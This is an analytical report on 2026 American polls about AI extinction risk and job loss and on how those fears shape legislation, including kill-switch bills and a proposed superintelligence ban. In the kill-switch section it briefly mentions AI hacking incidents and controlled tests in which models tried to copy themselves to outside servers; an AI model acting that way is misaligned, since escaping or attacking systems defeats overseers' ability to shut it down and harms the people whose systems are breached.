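The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The results from this poll and the others range from about a quarter of Americans to nearly three quarters.

| Poll in 2026 | What the pollster asked about | Result |
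|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

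Some of the spread may come from real change between spring and autumn, but much of it probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but would not call extinction likely. A threat to survival is also milder than the end of the human race, since people can survive a threat.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous, since a person may be very concerned about extinction they think very unlikely because it would be so terrible, or unconcerned about extinction they think fairly likely because they expect it to be centuries away. People also report high levels of concern about other dangers. In the earlier YouGov poll, about 70 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race.

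How a poll treats undecided people also affects its results. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18 per cent chose "not sure", whereas only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding the undecided would have raised YouGov's figure from 45 to 54 per cent.

People sometimes rate a broad danger lower than one of its parts. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were. A month later, 45 per cent were concerned that AI, which is only one technology, would do so. The difference is small enough to be chance, but AI researchers gave equally illogical answers when a survey asked them about extinction in general and extinction through loss of control.

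A condition in a survey question can also push people towards an answer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults posted on the Future of Life Institute's website, found that about half thought serious harm very likely from advanced AI "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition would make most things sound dangerous, so it may have raised the share.

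The same problem affects questions about what to do. When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow down. A campaigner for a pause would prefer the first result, and an opponent could use the second to argue that most people don't want one.

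Headlines add their own wording to poll results. Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but the poll asked about the size of a risk, not about terror. The 63 per cent majority also includes people who called the risk moderate, and without them it falls to 37 per cent. When YouGov asked in April which words described people's feelings about AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 23 per cent chose "scared".

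### Other people's jobs

More Americans expect AI to destroy jobs than expect it to take their own. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to lead to fewer job opportunities, rather than more or about the same number, rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. A much smaller share of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. YouGov has asked workers a similar question about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut.

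| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, all adults: fewer job opportunities | – | – | 56% | 70% |
| Quinnipiac, workers: own job may become obsolete | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |
| YouGov, workers: may lose own job, hours or pay | 35% | 34–35% | 35% | 36% |
| YouGov, workers: fewer jobs in own industry | – | 48% | 31% | 41% |

YouGov's figure for workers' own jobs has stayed between 34 and 36 per cent since July 2023, while office workers learned to use chatbots. Quinnipiac's rose by 9 points in the year to March 2026. The different wording may explain why the levels differ, but not why only one of them rose. Both pollsters put these questions only to people with jobs, about 500 of them in YouGov's 2026 poll, so the samples are smaller and the margins of error larger.

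In June 2025, a month after Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, 31 per cent of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their industry, down from 48 per cent in August 2024. If the forecast frightened workers, the effect was small or took time to appear. By April 2026 the share had risen to 41 per cent, which could reflect Shumer's essay, reports of layoffs or better AI tools.

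People can fear for jobs in general but not for their own without contradicting themselves. Suppose every worker expects AI to eliminate one job in five and has no idea which. They would all tell a pollster that the number of jobs will fall, yet each could reasonably expect to keep working. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in its headline that Americans expected job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear.

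People also know their own jobs first-hand, but hear about the national job market mostly from the news and other people. In April 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. In the same poll, 74 per cent said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 2 per cent said it had happened to them. Most of those who expected job losses therefore can't have been generalising from their own experience or that of people they knew.

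Polls disagree on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs. But CBS News (2026), which polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, though most younger people still expected it to. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on interviews on 22–28 June, found that young adults' concern about AI had continued to climb and that worry over job loss was rising.

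### Belief without priority

The Argument also asked the 3,008 voters it surveyed to name their top two issues. Only 6 per cent named AI, although 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely. This is the clearest evidence that believing in a risk differs from treating it as a priority, because the same people answered both questions.

A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not name it as a leading issue. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did name AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who held that belief. Another 4 per cent named AI without thinking extinction likely, or about one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but they suggest that believing extinction likely made a voter hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

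The headline's "Don't care" overstates the figures. Voters could list only two issues, so anyone who ranked AI third would count as not caring. The timing of the expected disaster also matters. In the earlier YouGov poll, 51 per cent of Americans thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but someone who expects that to happen centuries from now can sensibly vote on more immediate issues, such as food prices.

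Other voters may say that extinction is likely without having thought much about it, as people often do when a pollster asks about something remote. But AI researchers, who presumably have thought about it, show a similar gap. Far more of them gave catastrophe a substantial probability than called it their greatest worry.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt the Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The poll offers some support for Jain's view. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing,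 the two industries that already have the most contact with AI.

Job loss is more likely than takeover to become salient in this way, because people can experience it one household at a time. Takeover could become salient only through warnings or incidents that fall short of it. The Argument's interviews took place before the summer's AI break-ins, Coxon's post and the November midterm elections, so the 6 per cent figure may be out of date. Repeating the question with the same two-issue limit would show whether the autumn's warnings changed people's priorities as well as their answers about risk.

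### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms has two versions. One assumes that each person can worry about only so much, so someone who starts to fear a superintelligence will think less about biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this version in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or its benefits, then asked how worried participants were about each kind of danger. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

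Polls are consistent with the last result. In April 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about fake video and audio, 54 per cent about privacy and 45 per cent about AI replacing human jobs. Only 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race. But 57 per cent were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", so many people who were not very concerned about extinction were very concerned about a milder loss of control. In September, after weeks of warnings about extinction, 52 per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

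With so many participants, Hoes and Gilardi could have detected a fairly small distraction effect, so their result is strong evidence about what a few headlines do within minutes, but weaker evidence about what years of coverage do. Rating scales also don't force anyone to choose between concerns. A reader can rate both extinction and discrimination five out of five, then donate all of a £50 charity budget to preventing extinction.

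The other version of the distraction claim is about institutions, so experiments on individual readers can't test it. Newspapers, legislatures and research funders have a fixed amount of space, time or money, so giving more to one danger can leave less for another even if nobody's worries change. Up to the autumn of 2024, economic harm appeared in more than three times as many news articles as existential risk, so existential risk had not taken over the news, at least by then. But those counts can't show how much coverage present harms would have had if nobody had mentioned extinction.

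AI is at 6 per cent on voters' lists of issues, so both kinds of AI danger also compete with every other political issue for attention. A warning about extinction could draw attention away from biased software, or it could help people who campaign about biased software by getting AI discussed where it otherwise wouldn't be. To find out which, researchers could show people different news coverage for weeks, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among AI's dangers, and between AI and everything else.

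## How the fears reach governments

In mid-2026 only 6 per cent of American voters put AI among their top two issues. Yet legislators in 48 US states introduced at least 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Politicians evidently write bills about an issue before it becomes a top concern for voters, though turning those bills into law is much harder.

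### Problems, proposals and timing

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why governments suddenly act on issues they have ignored for years. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three things have to coincide:

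1. Officials recognise a situation as a problem they ought to do something about, perhaps because of a disaster or a worsening statistic.
2. Specialists already have a proposal that looks workable and affordable and that politicians can accept.
3. The political moment is favourable, because of an election, a change in the public mood or pressure from organised groups.

Kingdon called such a moment a "policy window". It often closes quickly because attention moves on, the people in charge change, or politicians feel they have done enough. Suppose residents have complained about a road junction for years, and an engineer has already drawn up a plan for a roundabout. A cyclist is badly hurt there a month before a council election, and the council votes for the roundabout, though it might have put up a sign instead if no plan had been ready.

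Governments can have little time to act on a fear before it fades. Falling unemployment had already eased the fear of automation by the time the US commission on automation reported in 1966. Bill Joy's warning in 2000 met a different obstacle, because scientists would not accept his only proposal.

The model is better as a checklist than as a forecast, because when a government does nothing, anyone can say afterwards that one of the three conditions was missing. But if the model is right, proposals should usually be older than the events that bring them to a vote, and people can check whether they are.

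### Emails to 7,300 offices

A fear can help with the first condition only if it gets legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories do this better than facts. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background about the think tank, and stressed either the ethics of AI or technological competition.

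"Engagement" meant clicking a link to a story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending a webinar in December 2021. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, 64 would have engaged with the expert information and 67 with the story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two kinds of message as equally effective.

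The random assignment and large sample make this good evidence that a story can get a legislator's office to look at an unfamiliar subject. But a click doesn't show that the legislator agreed or would vote accordingly, and an aide may have done the clicking. The stories were also nonfiction. One was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error. Neither concerned machine takeover or unemployment.

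Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, and so did those in legislatures with more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff point out that the second pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to inform legislators, since those with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether public discussion draws the attention of Congress. It compared about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Together, members posted about 6.7 such tweets in an average week. They posted about 1.5 more (22 per cent) when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation. A similar rise in congressional tweeting went with only 2 per cent more public tweets.

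More public discussion of AI and economic innovation was associated with 20 per cent more tweets from Congress on that subject. The increases were 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for international competition, but both could be due to chance. The innovation category was mainly about growth, productivity and industry, so the result does not show that Congress responds to fears about jobs. The study had no separate category for unemployment or takeover.

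Schiff warns that the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same events. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff concluded that experts mainly drove the American AI agenda and that the public did not shape concrete solutions. The two results are compatible if public discussion helps politicians notice AI while specialists write the proposals.

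### Frankenstein in Parliament

Fiction has appeared in official documents too. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot to show that people have long imagined building intelligent machines. It also cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. The resolution applies these laws to designers and manufacturers because nobody can translate them into machine code.

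The stories had little influence on the resolution's recommendations. Most of these concern matters such as insurance, registration and who pays when a robot causes damage, and members could have removed the reference to Frankenstein without changing them. The possible exception is a request to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" with legal responsibilities. In a 2018 open letter, experts in robotics, law and ethics blamed this idea partly on a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". But companies are already legal persons, so the members could have got the idea from company law.

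The draft stated both fears more strongly than the final text. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who wrote it, warned that AI might threaten humanity's control of its own creation and even the survival of the species. The final text says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The majority also refused to endorse a basic income as an answer to job losses, and Delvaux publicly regretted that colleagues had ignored the possible effects on employment. The resolution was not binding, and the European Union has not created electronic persons. An annex advised designers to build in "kill switches", an idea legislators took up again years later.

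Campaigners use fiction more deliberately. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events. The campaigners used science fiction to ease conversation, not as the source of their views. They had a reason to play down science fiction's influence, since critics accused them of scaremongering, but Carpenter drew on her observations of their work as well as their own accounts.

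Carpenter had described this use of fiction in an earlier blog post, Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013). Tom Malinowski, a former Washington director of Human Rights Watch, had made a comic *Terminator* video for a legal debate about whether to ban such weapons. The scholars Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann had listed several ways popular culture might affect policy, such as filling a gap in officials' knowledge or providing a metaphor that makes a policy more appealing. Carpenter suggested that a silly reference also works as a "lubricant" by letting opponents laugh together during a serious argument. Carpenter also attributed most of the science-fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers, not to the campaign groups.

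A film may have had a little more influence on President Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain, which Biden had watched at Camp David, gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, but his staff had been working on it for months and he had already met AI experts, so the film probably added to a concern he already had.

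### A question about survival becomes a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which the senator called "my biggest nightmare in the long term".

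Altman had written the sentence in a 2015 blog post, where he explained that such a machine could kill everyone without being evil. Blumenthal quoted it correctly but wrongly took it to be about job loss. Altman did not correct him, and replied that AI would have a significant effect on employment and that he expected the new jobs to be better ones. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, then said that Altman's worst fear was probably not unemployment and that he had still not named it. Altman answered only in broad terms, saying that his industry might cause "significant harm to the world".

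Senators hear about unemployment from constituents and have monthly statistics, committees and programmes to deal with it. In 2023 they had almost nothing comparable for machine takeover, so it was easy to treat a warning about takeover as one about jobs. Blumenthal may also have been offering a witness a polite way to back away from an extreme statement, and one exchange isn't enough evidence that legislators generally confuse the two fears.

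Blumenthal's confusion did not last. That autumn the Senate AI Working Group began a series of forums with more than 150 experts, including separate sessions on the workforce and on "doomsday scenarios". In September 2025 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to government tests, including tests for loss of control.

### Speeches, bills and rules

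A speech commits a politician to very little. A bill is written in legal language, but nobody has to obey it until it becomes law. Many governments can sign a diplomatic declaration and face no penalty for ignoring it. Only a binding rule can force a company to act, and a new government can undo that rule.

| Measure | Kind | Main fear | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI, October 2023 | Binding rule | Takeover, among others | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
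| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Diplomatic declaration | Takeover, among others | 28 countries and the EU signed; no penalties |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding rule | Takeover, among others | Developers of general-purpose AI have had duties since August 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Binding rule | Takeover, among others | In force since January 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | Unemployment | Senators introduced it in November 2025 |
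| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Bill | Unemployment, among others | Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Takeover, among others | Not passed by 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill | Takeover | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Takeover | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026 |
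| Manchester Compact | Diplomatic proposal | Takeover | Britain plans to seek agreement in 2027 |

Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May 2023 extinction warning in an address to the European Parliament that September. At a British summit at Bletchley Park in November, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm.

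The EU's AI Act fits Kingdon's account well. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained little on general-purpose AI. When ChatGPT later made such systems famous, negotiators added rules for them to the bill already under negotiation. Without that bill, drafting new rules would probably have taken years.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, a milder version by the same state senator, which relied more on disclosure and reporting.

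### Two kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July. News of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had come out that week, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) presented it as the trigger for lawmakers' demands.

The hack gave legislators a reason to bring forward ideas that they and others already had. The 2017 resolution had recommended kill switches for robots, and California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In late June, Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

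Lieu's office described the bill's three main parts in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. Lieu's office adds that the Commerce Department had already shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, awkwardly using an export law meant for another purpose.

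A switch works only if someone knows in time that it is needed, and a report written after an incident would come too late. Norbert Wiener worried that people would not know in time with fast machines. The switch must also reach every copy of the system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill, mentioned controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers.

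The Republican senator John Kennedy has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the switch with the companies. In September, Kennedy told the Senate that AI might escape control through "recursive self-improvement", a newer name for the process in Good's argument. He asked for unanimous consent, so a single objection, from fellow Republican Rand Paul, blocked the bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes this sound like a defeat by the whole chamber. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

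*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the next day that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that he wanted his bill passed before the outgoing Congress ended. Any bill still pending when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

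### Bernie Sanders joins the two fears

Senator Bernie Sanders has made speeches and written bills about both fears, often together. His article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* moves within a paragraph from changes in the economy to the "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In a Senate speech on 25 February, he called AI part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026), but neither the article nor the speech changed any law.

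In March 2026 he put forward a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had protected the public from AI. The first finding in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". Kingdon observed that people often attach a remedy they already favour to a problem that is getting attention. A moratorium could appeal both to people who feared catastrophe and to those worried about their power bills.

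On 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied heavily on the summer's hacking incidents. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep them.

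The bill appeared on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main terms:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
- federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems
- up to 20 years in prison for some violations

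Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first half of this definition would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms people at chess and has solved mathematical problems that people could not, so an inspector would need to know which abilities count and how many of them a system must have. The second half is closer to what people fear, but testing a system for that ability could be dangerous.

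Opponents also argue that China would continue if the United States stopped, which is Vernor Vinge's old objection to any ban. Sanders proposes an international agreement in response, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Vinge's objection is much weaker if each country can check that the other has stopped, but the bill can only direct the United States to seek such an agreement.

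By September many people recognised the problem the bill addressed, and the bill offered a detailed proposal, but political conditions were unfavourable. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposed more oversight. The day before Sanders unveiled the ban, which would put the same term into criminal law, Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". Conditions were better in California, where Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

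### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

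So far this is a speech and a diplomatic plan, and it binds no country. Britain has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model. A parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles first. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he can do without anyone else's agreement.

The compact would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if governments accepted independent checks, because a signatory could then fail a check. But the G20 includes the United States, and Trump has resisted even domestic oversight.

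### Policy on job loss

Governments have far more experience with unemployment than with machine takeover. They already pay benefits, retrain workers and create public jobs, and can expand these programmes without mentioning AI. A list of AI bills therefore understates what governments could do in a slump.

In the United States, Sanders recently introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office cited threats to jobs, privacy and mental health as reasons for the bill. According to Cappelletti, a one-time tax on the companies' stock would finance the fund. Like the guaranteed income that campaigners proposed in 1964, the fund could give people a share of the income machines generate, even if they had no job.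 It might also give the public some say over what the companies build.

Other measures are mainly meant to track layoffs linked to automation. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing the required notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

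Counting the jobs lost to AI matters because governments don't yet agree that there is a problem. The hacking incidents had dates, victims and a known cause, whereas a company that dismisses 500 people may have done so because it bought AI, lost customers or hired too many people two years earlier. In Kingdon's account, a reliable statistic can turn a vague worry into a recognised problem. Without one, politicians use whatever numbers they can find. In October 2025 Sanders's committee staff published an estimate, produced with ChatGPT's help, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

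Reports from employers may not be much more reliable. A company might credit AI for its layoffs to impress investors, or blame something else to avoid bad publicity or a new tax.
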